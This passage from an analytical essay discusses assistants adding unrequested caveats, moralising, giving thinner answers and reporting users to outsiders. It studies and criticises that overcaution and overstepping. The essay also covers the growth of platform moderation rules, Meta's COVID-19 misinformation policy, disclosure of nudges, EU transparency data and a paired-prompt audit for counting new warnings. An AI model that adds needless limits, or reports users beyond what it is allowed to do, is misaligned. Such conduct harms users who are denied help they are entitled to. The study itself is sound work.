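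The largest change came on 8 January 2020, when the guidelines grew from 618 words to 2,001. They also became harder to read, according to a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. According to the abstract, their "lexical complexity" rose too, but the paper's measure of it, the number of different words divided by the total, fell throughout, including from about 56% to 42% in January 2020. This ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so we can learn little about the rules from the drop.

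TikTok's 2018 guidelines already discouraged spam, fake engagement and misleading content. In January 2020 TikTok gathered these rules under a new heading, "Integrity and authenticity", which was mostly reorganisation. In December 2020 it added a sentence saying that it might make some content, such as spam, harder to find. By March 2022 that sentence had become a section on videos that users could still search for but TikTok would not recommend. The section covered "unoriginal" and "low-quality" videos, very short clips and still images, none of which is obviously dangerous.

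Part of this growth was late disclosure of existing practices. Chan and colleagues note that in September 2019, leaked documents already described TikTok marking some videos as visible only to the person who posted them, over a year before the guidelines mentioned anything similar. Someone who dated this practice or OpenAI's police referrals from the companies' rulebooks would have put the start too late.

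Dubois and Reepschlager (2024), in *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time*, compared Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2005 to 2020 and found that definitions had become more complex and nuanced in phases. Nuance can narrow a rule as well as widen it, for instance by adding an exception, as YouTube did in 2019 when it clarified that it might allow hate speech in a video with an educational or artistic purpose. Dubois and Reepschlager also found that users were at first supposed to deal with abuse, but the companies later added themselves, then technology and outside bodies such as civil society groups. This change is stronger evidence of a growing role for the companies than a word count, because it concerns what they undertook to do.

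The number of interventions may not rise when a rule widens, either. Mchangama and colleagues report that YouTube removed 18,950 videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 in the same quarter of 2019, after it had widened its rule. But Twitter widened its rule in the first half of 2021 and acted against 2% fewer accounts. It widened the rule again that December, and the number of accounts it acted against fell 19% for the half-year. People may have posted less of the forbidden material, or Twitter may have enforced the rule less, but outsiders lacked the data to tell which.

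Twitter also attributed a very large rise in enforcement in late 2020 partly to its ban on spreading fearful stereotypes, but that ban had been in the published policy since October 2018. Either Twitter did not enforce it for two years or its explanation was wrong. Either way, users could not have learned from the rulebook what Twitter was enforcing.

### The life of the COVID-19 rules

Facebook's rules on COVID-19 misinformation are unusual because the company documented almost the whole process by which a narrow rule became broad and was then withdrawn. Before the pandemic, the company (which renamed itself Meta in 2021) removed misinformation only when local experts told it that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. Meta (2022) describes two brief exceptions for health claims. In Pakistan it removed false claims about the polio vaccine after health workers were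 killed, and in Samoa it removed nine vaccine hoaxes during a deadly measles outbreak.

On 28 January 2020 the company adopted a rule that applied to whole categories of claims worldwide. It would remove a claim if three conditions held:

1. There was a public health emergency.
2. Health authorities said that the claim was false.
3. The same authorities said that the claim could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

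Two days later the World Health Organization declared a global emergency, and the company announced the rule as "an extension of our existing policies". Its example of a forbidden claim was that drinking bleach cures the virus. It also promised "proactive sweeps" to find such posts.

According to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), Facebook had removed hundreds of thousands of posts by mid-April 2020. It had put warnings on about 40 million more in March alone. It also extended the intervention from authors to readers, by showing messages to people who had only liked or commented on a post that it later removed. In December 2020 it turned these messages into personal notifications, with a picture of the post and the reason for its removal.

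The list of forbidden claims then grew in steps. In early December 2020, Facebook banned false claims about the coming COVID-19 vaccines, such as that they contained microchips. MPR News' *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reports that the company had by then removed 12 million posts under its coronavirus rules. On 8 February 2021, Facebook extended the ban to false claims about vaccines in general, including the old claim that they cause autism, and to the claim that COVID-19 was man-made.

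The claim about the virus's origin seems not to have met the third condition. Someone who thinks a laboratory made the virus has just as much reason to wear a mask or stay at home, and might even be more careful. Belief in a cover-up could reduce trust in health advice, but that leads to harm much less directly than drinking bleach does. On 26 May 2021, after about three and a half months, Facebook stopped removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations". Rosen's explanation concerns whether the claim was false and does not mention whether it had ever been dangerous.

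By June 2022 the list had 80 claims. Meta also reduced the reach of posts that broke no rule but might make people hesitate to get vaccinated. These posts, which Meta lists in an appendix, included criticism of a parent for vaccinating a child and shocking stories about vaccines, even those about "potentially true events". The official standard for removal had stayed the same for more than two years, but Meta had extended a weaker measure, reducing reach, to true statements.

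Much of this was defensible. At the start, the World Health Organization had a single web page about the disease, and an effective vaccine was of little use if people refused it. Health authorities, not Facebook's staff, judged what was false. But the company asked them only whether claims were false and whether they were dangerous, which left out the value of letting people argue about a subject that scientists had not settled.

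The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, counted 27 million removals from March 2020 to July 2022. Meta restored 1.3 million of these after appeals, or just under 5%. That figure is a poor guide to how many removals were needless, because many people never appeal and appeals succeed only when a reviewer misapplied the rule. Moderators who removed posts about the virus's origin were applying the rule correctly.

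### How the rules ended

In July 2022, two and a half years after adopting the rules, Meta itself asked the Board whether to keep removing these claims or switch to labeling them and reducing their reach. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, described the rules as a response to "extraordinary circumstances" that had since changed.

The Board answered in April 2023 that Meta should keep removing dangerous falsehoods while the emergency lasted, but should review each of the 80 claims, perhaps every three or six months, and publish its reasons. Two weeks later, on 5 May, the World Health Organization ended the emergency, so the first of Meta's three conditions no longer held. On 16 June the company announced that the rules no longer applied globally. They still applied in countries that had an emergency, but only to posts that somebody brought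 to Meta's attention.

The emergency condition worked in that it let the company stop without anyone having to admit a mistake. But it had two weaknesses. It limited how long the rule lasted, but not how many claims it covered, so the list could grow from a few false cures to 80 items during the emergency. And Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* explains that once the emergency was over, the company saw no need to go through the claims one by one. As a result, nobody published an account of which bans had been worthwhile, which would have been useful in the next epidemic.

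In 2022 Meta "strongly" recommended keeping one global policy because posts cross borders and the same reviewers often cover several countries. These technical difficulties may have been real, but they did not stop Meta from applying the rule country by country a year later, though in a reduced form.

### Meta's reversal in 2025

The larger retreat came on 7 January 2025, when Meta rolled back parts of its hate speech rules and its fact-checking programme. In a video message, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression" and complained that governments and the established media had "pushed to censor more and more". Zuckerberg, speaking less than two weeks before Donald Trump took office, named "recent elections" as a catalyst (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*).

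Other companies have moved in the same direction. Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules in November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought it. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company told a congressional committee that YouTube would offer a chance to rejoin to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped.

Meta also acknowledged that its automated systems had made many mistakes, and there was plenty of evidence for that. *Scope Creep* describes how the writer Ijeoma Oluo posted screenshots of racist messages and death threats she had received, and Facebook suspended her account but left the threats alone. The digital rights group EFF, which had opposed Apple's plan to scan photos, welcomed the admission about automation. But it hoped Meta would apply the looser rules to everyone, and "not just to hot-button U.S. political topics". It pointed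 to reports from that week that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content.

EFF's worry is a reason to ask the same questions when a company cuts back its rules as when it extends them. A company that had widened its rules to protect minorities, and had sometimes silenced them by mistake, could have fixed the mistakes and kept the protection. Dropping the protection is a separate decision that needs its own evidence about how much abuse the old rule prevented, even though a company can describe either decision as making "fewer mistakes".

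### A ratchet, or pressure in both directions

One reading of this history is that rules only grow, or at least never shrink all the way back, as in Higgs's ratchet. The table of eight platforms supports this reading, since no kind of content appeared in fewer rulebooks in 2023 than in 2014, and seven of the eight companies had widened their rules. Even the end of the COVID-19 rules partly fits, because Meta, which had no such rule before 2020, kept its three conditions and can apply them again in another emergency.

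The other reading is that a platform's rules widen or narrow depending on who can hurt the company at the time. Mchangama and colleagues describe pressure for wider rules from a 2017 German law, the European Union and advertisers. In July 2020, more than 1,200 businesses and civil society groups joined a campaign to stop advertising on Facebook. Texas and Florida pushed the other way, passing laws to make platforms carry speech they might otherwise remove. After the 2024 election, the national government was also about to change hands.

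The second reading explains more, because a pure ratchet cannot account for YouTube's narrower rules between 2008 and 2019 or for Meta's reversal. The table's data end in the spring of 2023, possibly near a peak, so any study that stopped there would have found growth. Zuckerberg's own explanation also fits the second reading, though he may not have meant it to. He blamed political pressure for the earlier growth and named an election among the reasons for the retreat.

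His account of the growth is also convenient for Meta. In documents from the time, Meta presented the COVID-19 rules as its own choice, made on the advice of health experts, but it may also have written those documents to please the readers of the day. The German law helps test claims about pressure, because platforms widened their rules both before and after it, and not all at the same time.

Growth and retreat do seem to happen differently. Growth mostly came in small additions, such as one more protected characteristic or a few more claims on a list. The retreats were fewer and larger, and they followed a new owner, an election or the end of a declared emergency. With so few retreats, this could be chance. If the pattern is real, users will probably live with all the unneeded rules until something outside the company changes, rather than see them removed one at a time. When that change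 comes, they may lose some good rules along with the bad.

### What carries over to a private conversation

Some of these pressures are weaker when the exchange is private. The people targeted by a hateful post can see it and organise, advertisers can object to appearing beside it, and its author and followers notice if the platform deletes it. A chat with an assistant has no such onlookers, so public argument about assistants depends even more on the rare cases that reach court or the news.

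Appeals also work differently for AI assistants. Meta could restore 1.3 million posts it had removed. An operator can restore a banned account, but an answer the assistant withheld is no use to the user once the need for it has passed.

An operator also differs from a platform because the assistant writes half of the conversation. A platform can leave a post alone, and many people would regard that as neutral. An assistant has to reply somehow, and the developer is as responsible for a reply without a caveat as for a reply with one. This gives operators a better reason to intervene than platforms have. It also lets them intervene through the wording of any answer, without deleting anything or adding to a log of removals.

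That makes the history of reduced reach the most relevant part of the platforms' record. TikTok and Meta set a fairly high bar for deleting posts and a much lower one for making them hard to find. Because making a post hard to find looked mild, the platforms could do it even to dull videos and true stories. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is an answer with less detail than it would otherwise give. OpenAI announced that it limits information about past attacks in this way, but a user who gets a thin answer on another subject can't tell whether the model left out detail as a precaution or lacked the information.

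AI assistants also have a gap between published rules and practice, and it is probably wider than on platforms. With Twitter, the uncertainty was about when it began to enforce one published rule. An assistant's behaviour depends on more than published guidance, and the Platform Governance Archive can record only what companies publish. The archive can show the day a developer changed a sentence about self-harm or violence, but finding out whether the assistant then behaved differently would require asking it the same questions before and after the change.

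## What disclosure can and cannot limit

Social media companies' rulebooks were a poor guide to what the companies enforced, and an AI assistant's interventions are even harder to see from outside. An obvious remedy is to make operators disclose more. Supporters of nudging already rely on openness as their main safeguard, although they ask for less of it than one might expect.

### The publicity test

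In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein propose that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens, and they recommend the same test to companies. Their reasons are that officials who would be embarrassed by exposure probably have something to be embarrassed about, and that officials who hide their methods treat people as objects to manage. They think subliminal advertising fails the test even if the cause is good.

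Thaler and Sunstein take this publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls, but Rawls's condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is stronger. In the society he describes, people know the principles they live under and know that everyone else accepts them. Thaler and Sunstein ask only whether the planner would be willing to defend the measure, so an operator can pass their test without telling users that the measure exists.

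OpenAI's police referrals show the difference between being willing to defend a practice and disclosing it. The company may well have been willing to defend the referrals, but for the two months or more before it disclosed them, users could not object to a practice they had not heard of. Outsiders can also check what a company published and when, but not what it would have been willing to say.

The test does some good inside a company, since a manager who imagines reading about a measure in tomorrow's newspaper may drop it. It works less well against scope creep, because the individual steps usually aren't shameful.

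### Announcing a practice and announcing each use of it

A company can tell people that it uses a kind of intervention, or it can tell a user that the intervention is happening now. A cafeteria could explain on its website that it arranges food to encourage healthy eating, or put a sign saying so on the shelf. The philosopher Luc Bovens drew this distinction in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009). He thought that many nudges work best when people don't notice them, and he wanted governments to use only those that an attentive person could spot.

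Some of an assistant's interventions are obvious, such as a helpline banner or a locked chat. A shortened answer about a past attack is hard to notice, though one added sentence saying it was shortened would fix that. Steering by opinion is just as hard to notice, because Pradhan and colleagues found that when models criticise a user's position, their responses seldom disclose that the model has one of its own.

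Telling the user at the time is not always wise. A message that OpenAI is about to call the police could prompt an attacker to act sooner, so OpenAI might have to wait until the police agree before notifying the user. Notices can also become a nuisance, because an assistant that explained every omission would add more caveats to its answers.

A notice in the chat lets the user rephrase the question, look elsewhere or complain. But each user sees only their own chats, so they can't tell from the notice whether twice as many people received it this year as last year. They can't tell from a general announcement either.

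### Whether announced nudges still work

Experiments on defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them, suggest that disclosing an intervention usually doesn't spoil it. Operators might resist disclosure because they expect that it will.

George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether defaults still influence people who are told about them in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015). Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to speak. The form had an answer already selected, which favoured prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups' choices.

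That study involved no real consequences, but Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Participants in a German laboratory could give part of €10 to climate protection, and the form suggested €8. The suggestion raised contributions, and telling participants that it might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. Floor Kroese and colleagues found a similar result in 2016, when Dutch railway station shops moved healthy snacks next to the till. Sales of those snacks rose whether or not a sign explained the move.

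The first two cases involved defaults, which have a fairly large effect for disclosure to weaken. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 experiments on defaults in 2019 and estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But a small experiment could find "no significant difference" even if disclosure modestly weakened the effect. The results also may not apply to break reminders and warnings, which are messages, not defaults. For nudges of all kinds, a 2022 analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reduced that to about 0.04 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and disclosure can't weaken an effect that small by much.

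Disclosure can even strengthen a default's effect. Yavor Paunov and colleagues found in 2019 that explaining how a default works sometimes made people more likely to go along with it, perhaps because whoever set it seemed more honest.

Operators therefore have a weaker excuse for secrecy than they might think. The same results suggest that disclosure does little to protect users, since people who know about a nudge mostly follow it anyway. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that participants thought openly explained defaults were fairer but were still swayed by them. Asking people to spell out their own preferences about the options reduced the effect more. An assistant could do this by asking the user who wanted to stop at eleven whether she still does. To limit the growth of interventions, disclosure will mostly have to work through journalists, researchers and regulators, who can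 compare interventions from year to year.

### What outsiders need in order to see growth

Those people would need six things from an operator, for each kind of intervention:

1. The triggers, meaning the subjects and signals that can set it off, and whose chats the operator examines for them.
2. The threshold, at least in words precise enough that a change would be noticeable.
3. Counts with denominators. If referrals rise from 200 to 300 while the number of users also rises by half, each user's chance of a referral has stayed the same.
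4. Error rates for both needless interventions and missed cases, with an account of how the operator estimated them.
5. Appeals, including how many people appealed, how many succeeded and which measures nobody can appeal against.
6. A dated record of changes, with the old wording still available.

Much of this list is familiar from social media. In 2018 a group of academics and civil society organisations published the Santa Clara Principles, which called on platforms to report how many removals and suspensions they made, notify the people affected and offer a way to appeal. A longer version in 2021 added figures on successful appeals and automated decisions. Apple, Google, Facebook and other large companies endorsed the principles, but they did so voluntarily and without committing to a deadline.

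### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure up

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 meets little of the third requirement and none of the fourth. It is a single total, and Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter to compare it with and no way to check it independently. If next quarter's total is 400, readers won't know whether ChatGPT's users became more dangerous, OpenAI's detectors improved or its reviewers lowered their threshold for referral.

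By contrast, OpenAI publishes how many government requests for user data it receives, how often it discloses data and how many accounts this affects. From July to December 2025, it received 224 requests for information other than the content of chats and disclosed data in response to 146 (65%). It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data for one. Its transparency page lists 620 requests of the first kind and 28 emergency requests for the following six months, so the public can see that both nearly tripled. A comparable table for referrals could give the number of conversations flagged by software, conversations escalated by reviewers, referrals and accounts involved, without identifying anyone.

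Even a careful count needs a definition of what is being counted. OpenAI says that its total for child abuse reports includes supplements to earlier reports, and that it may report the same user or content more than once. The number of people reported is therefore smaller than the number of reports, and the same could be true of police referrals.

The planned Community Safety Report may fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect and investigate threats, to include anonymised examples and to cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. But according to Rijo, it has not promised any particular figure, such as referrals by country, chats ended or errors in its age estimates, only "meaningful findings" and relevant data to support them. An operator that chooses its findings first and then selects data to support them can leave out unfavourable results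 without publishing a false number. This would be harder if the company announced a fixed set of figures to report before it knew the results.

Appeals are just as hard to track. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". That may just be clumsy wording, but OpenAI did not say how many outcomes it had reversed.

OpenAI has shown in another area that it can publish much more. On 16 November 2026 it released a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that has sections on test results, known limitations and how the company chose the version it released. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which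 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%.

The card also reveals an embarrassing racial disparity. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier found 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism and liability has kept other companies from publishing such evaluations, which means nobody can tell whether those companies' classifiers are any better. They credit OpenAI for the disclosure and expect it to find the cause.

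The comparison with referrals is not entirely fair, because an image classifier can be tested on pictures that experts have already judged, while nobody can look up whether a man who made threats would have carried them out. OpenAI could still report how often its reviewers dismiss a flag, how often two reviewers disagree about the same chat, and what the police concluded, when the police share that with the company. The November announcement also introduced warnings in ChatGPT that remove the flagged conversation and suspend the user's access for 24 hours. The model card evaluates the image classifier but not these warnings.

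Anthropic's public record of changes is better. Since August 2024 it has published dated system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps, so readers can compare versions to see when an instruction appeared, such as one about users in distress. The record leaves out other sources of intervention, including habits acquired in training, classifier thresholds and the prompts of other companies that build on Claude. Prompts published in late 2025 also listed several reminders that Anthropic's systems could insert into a conversation, including one for long conversations, but didn't include their text.

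| | Triggers | Threshold | Counts | Error rates | Appeals | Dated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's police referrals | In general terms | A loose formula | One quarterly total | None | For bans, without figures | Scattered across posts |
| Planned Community Safety Report | Some explanation promised | Not promised | Unspecified data | No measure named | Not promised | Every six months |
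| OpenAI's image classifier | Defined categories | Trade-offs described | Estimates from tests | Yes, including by racial group | Not applicable | One dated card so far |
| Anthropic's system prompts | Partly | Partly, in words | None | None | None | Yes |

### What happened when Europe required reasons

The European Union has gone further than any voluntary scheme. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act requires a service that restricts a user's content or account to send that person a statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the service did, the facts it relied on, whether software detected the content or made the decision, which law or contract term applied, and how to contest the decision. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send a copy without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

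*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements in the database from ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform cited its own terms of service and not a law. The paper also found that the Commission's form had no field for how to contest a decision, although Article 17 requires that information in the statement itself. Of the form's 33 fields about content, only eight were mandatory in every case.

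Platforms used this freedom to say little. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms between March and October 2024. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. One of the vaguest reasons on the form, "scope of platform service", can mean anything from nudity to the language of a post. Platforms gave it in 42.68% of statements on average during the database's first 100 days and in 41.04% about a year later.

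Some entries in the database can't be right. On one day TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which it reported moderating content before anyone had published it. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions and that it always acted on the day the content appeared. Tessa and colleagues find this implausible, especially since X mostly reported synthetic media, which is hard for people to spot. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database.

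Tessa and colleagues used more than a billion records to check whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European elections of June 2024, as several had said they would. They found no clear sign of a change, but they could not tell whether the platforms had changed little or the records were too vague to show it. An outsider would have the same question about a growing intervention.

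LinkedIn was the exception, and the researchers learned more from one specific label it used than from hundreds of millions of vague ones. On 11 September 2024 the number of its statements jumped, and it had labelled many of them as concerning civic discourse or elections. The researchers could see that LinkedIn was removing comments from mid-July, about 45 days late, and that people had made almost all the decisions.

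The platforms are only partly to blame, because the form's 17 main categories overlap, as Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) found in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. Anything that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The Commission has since prescribed common templates for the periodic reports as well. Ranucci and colleagues cite *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) for the finding that platforms still follow different procedures. Better categories would not show whether a decision was correct, because the database leaves out the post itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) does not count this omission as a defect, since a public database on this scale has to exclude personal data.

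OpenAI already reports under the Act, and its report has a similar problem with categories. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service. A year with 900 suspensions and 100 warnings would give the same total as a year with 100 suspensions and 900 warnings, although the second is far milder. The company also counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content.

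The Act was written for services that restrict what people post. A caveat the user didn't ask for restricts nothing the user wrote, so the Act probably doesn't require a statement of reasons for it. A law for assistants would need its own categories, and the European experience suggests using a few specific compulsory fields instead of many optional ones.

### An audit from outside

Outsiders can measure caveats and warnings without waiting for the operator's figures. They can put the same questions to an old and a new version of an assistant and count the warnings that nobody asked for.

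An auditor writes 1,000 harmless prompts. The old version adds a warning to 40 of its answers, or 4%, and the new version to 60, or 6%. That is a rise of half, but chance could explain some of it. If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the usual test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

*z* = (0.06 − 0.04) / √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 2.05

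Here 0.05 is the average of the two rates. Researchers conventionally want a *z* above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a value that far from zero about one time in 20. The auditor's result barely passes this threshold. If the true rates are 4% and 6%, an audit of this size would miss the difference nearly half the time.

The auditor can do better with the same answers by comparing the versions prompt by prompt. Suppose they turn out like this:

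| | New version warns | New version does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version warns** | 35 | 5 |
| **Old version does not warn** | 25 | 935 |

The 970 prompts on which the versions agree say nothing about a change. Of the 30 on which they differ, 25 went towards more warnings and 5 towards fewer. If the new version were no more cautious, these should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, which statisticians use for paired results, gives

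*z* = (25 − 5) / √(25 + 5) ≈ 3.65

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 3,000 audits. Any version will add warnings to some prompts, such as those about medicines. Pairing compares the versions on the same prompt, which removes the differences between prompts that the first calculation treats as noise. With this much agreement between versions, about 315 paired prompts would give as strong a result as 1,000 unpaired ones. If the versions agreed on which prompts needed a warning only as often as expected by chance, pairing would not help and *z* would fall back to about 2.05.

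Pairing the answers also shows which subjects the new warnings concern. If 20 of the 25 are about sleep, the auditor has found a subject that the operator may never have announced. A person can read the 30 pairs in an afternoon, which helps because language models used as judges miscount caveats and referrals.

Gradual growth is harder to catch. If the rate rises from 4% to 6% in four equal steps, the first step gives an unpaired *z* of about 0.55, far below the usual threshold for significance. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one could report "no significant change" four times in a row while warnings rose by half. Because operators withdraw old models, the auditor should save the first version's answers and compare every later version with them. Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. With 12 comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real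 change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%.

The results can mislead in other ways. An assistant may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor should repeat each prompt and average the results. The test accounts need the same age, settings and chat history. The operator should not know the prompts in advance, because it could train the model on them. The auditor should also include some dangerous prompts, because a version that gives more needless warnings may also miss fewer real dangers, which might be a good trade-off.

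No such audit can cover police referrals, because a researcher who typed realistic threats to see what happened would waste police time and might be arrested. Outsiders can learn about reviewers' decisions only from what the operator publishes or lets them inspect.

### Whether publication helps people to evade detection

The most serious objection to disclosure is that if OpenAI published the exact signs that lead to a referral, someone planning an attack could read them and avoid showing them.

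The objection is strongest for lists of flagged words, classifier scores and signal weights, which an operator has good reason to keep secret. It is much weaker for the other items. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of chats that reviewers dismissed or the share of appeals that succeeded. Governments publish the definitions of crimes, including what counts as a threat, even though some people use them to stay just inside the law.

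OpenAI's conduct suggests that it accepts much of this. It has publicly explained how it loosened its referral criteria, which might help a careful attacker. The model card for its image classifier shows where the tool performs poorly, and offenders have reason to look for such gaps. The company evidently judged that letting other people use and improve the tool was worth that risk.

Many interventions also have no adversary. A break reminder that runs on a timer works just as well if everybody knows the timer's setting. A teenager might try to get around the homework reminder, but no one's life is at risk if they succeed. Self-harm is a harder case because, as Adam Raine's case suggests, a precise public description of what the safeguards miss could lead to deaths. Even there, an operator could keep the threshold private and still publish how often it shows a helpline, how often clinicians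 reviewing a sample think the helpline was needed, and when it last changed the threshold.

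## Fixed rules or judgement in the model's own guidance

Disclosure lets outsiders notice that a model's interventions have widened. A developer can also try to prevent this by telling the model when not to intervene. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this in their model guidance, but OpenAI relies more on written rules and Anthropic more on Claude's judgement.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" and "adding needless caveats" among the familiar failures of an over-cautious model. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

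Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. It calls moralising and various forms of paternalism disrespectful, but enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive. It mostly leaves Claude to decide which description fits a given conversation.

Anthropic is much stricter about contacting outsiders. It tells Claude to basically rule out reporting people's misconduct to them without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. When a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services, even if the business that deployed it has instructed otherwise.

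### How OpenAI's limits changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the assistant's default behaviours. In its example, the assistant tells a user once that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists that it is flat, the assistant replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for comments on this rule in particular, because an assistant that never argues might reinforce misinformation. In the same draft, OpenAI told the assistant to keep disclaimers on medical, legal and financial questions concise, and to recommend a professional where appropriate.

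In February 2025 OpenAI adopted a narrower limit, which forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. An assistant without an agenda can still criticise a user's plan. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also said the new section on refusals was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse. If that section is complete, OpenAI cannot add a subject for refusal without editing a public document. But the section doesn't cover caveats or warnings, so they can spread to new subjects without an edit.

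The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* set the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and the October 2025 version kept it. In October, OpenAI explained that it put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level of authority, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Users can override these instructions implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate implies permission to swear. The October version also barred the assistant from enforcing laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

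By contrast, the principles for under-18s that OpenAI added two months later are among the hard rules that users cannot override, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies these principles by teenagers' different developmental needs.

The March post also treats unasked moralising as a violation, such as when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the assistant first raises ethical questions about the business. In 2024 OpenAI had made benefiting humanity one of the assistant's own objectives. By March 2026 it described this as the company's goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. This limit is important because an assistant that sets out to benefit humanity could justify almost any intervention.

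### The revision of 29 October 2026

The current version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's stated reason was that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, meaning that the model should understand what matters to people and help them pursue it.

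Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI explains the other values. To support human agency, the model should leave people better able to understand their options and to decide and act on their own. Care covers paying attention to the circumstances of anyone affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and producing reliable work.

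OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that the model's style can adapt to what people prefer, but kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. The 2025 versions of the style guidance included a rule against condescending to users, so cutting such guidance risks removing limits on lecturing as well as advice about formatting.

Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and regrets that OpenAI dropped or played down "love humanity" and "be curious", both of which had been whole sections. He says that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Losing "love humanity" may still help keep interventions bounded, because it was at least as open-ended as "care". He also notes that users can now override the section on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which used to be a fixed rule.

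The change was smaller than it looks from the new headings. Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's guidance is still a system of rules, now with judgement added, whereas Anthropic's constitution puts character first and includes a few rules.

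### Arguments for rules and for judgement

OpenAI argued for explicit rules in the March post. If the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have nothing specific to debate. A more intelligent model would not solve this, because people disagree about values as well as facts. Published rules also make a model more predictable and "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

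For limiting scope creep, the most important advantage of fixed rules is that changes to them are visible. Suppose the guidance allows one health warning per conversation. To allow two, the developer has to edit the rule, and anyone who compares the versions can see the edit. If the guidance asks only for good judgement, the model could go from one warning to three after retraining without any change to the text.

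Specific rules are also easier to check. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidance, using each developer's models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These gaps show that a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but the researchers could measure them only because the statements were specific enough to test.

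OpenAI has released its own test suite and reports broad improvement from one model to the next. It acknowledges that judging older models by newer policies slightly distorts the comparison. Policy changes could also hide growth in interventions. If OpenAI loosened a limit on warnings, a model that warned more often could score just as well as its predecessor because the standard had changed too. An auditor who wants to detect growth should therefore test every model against one fixed, earlier version of the policies as well as the current one.

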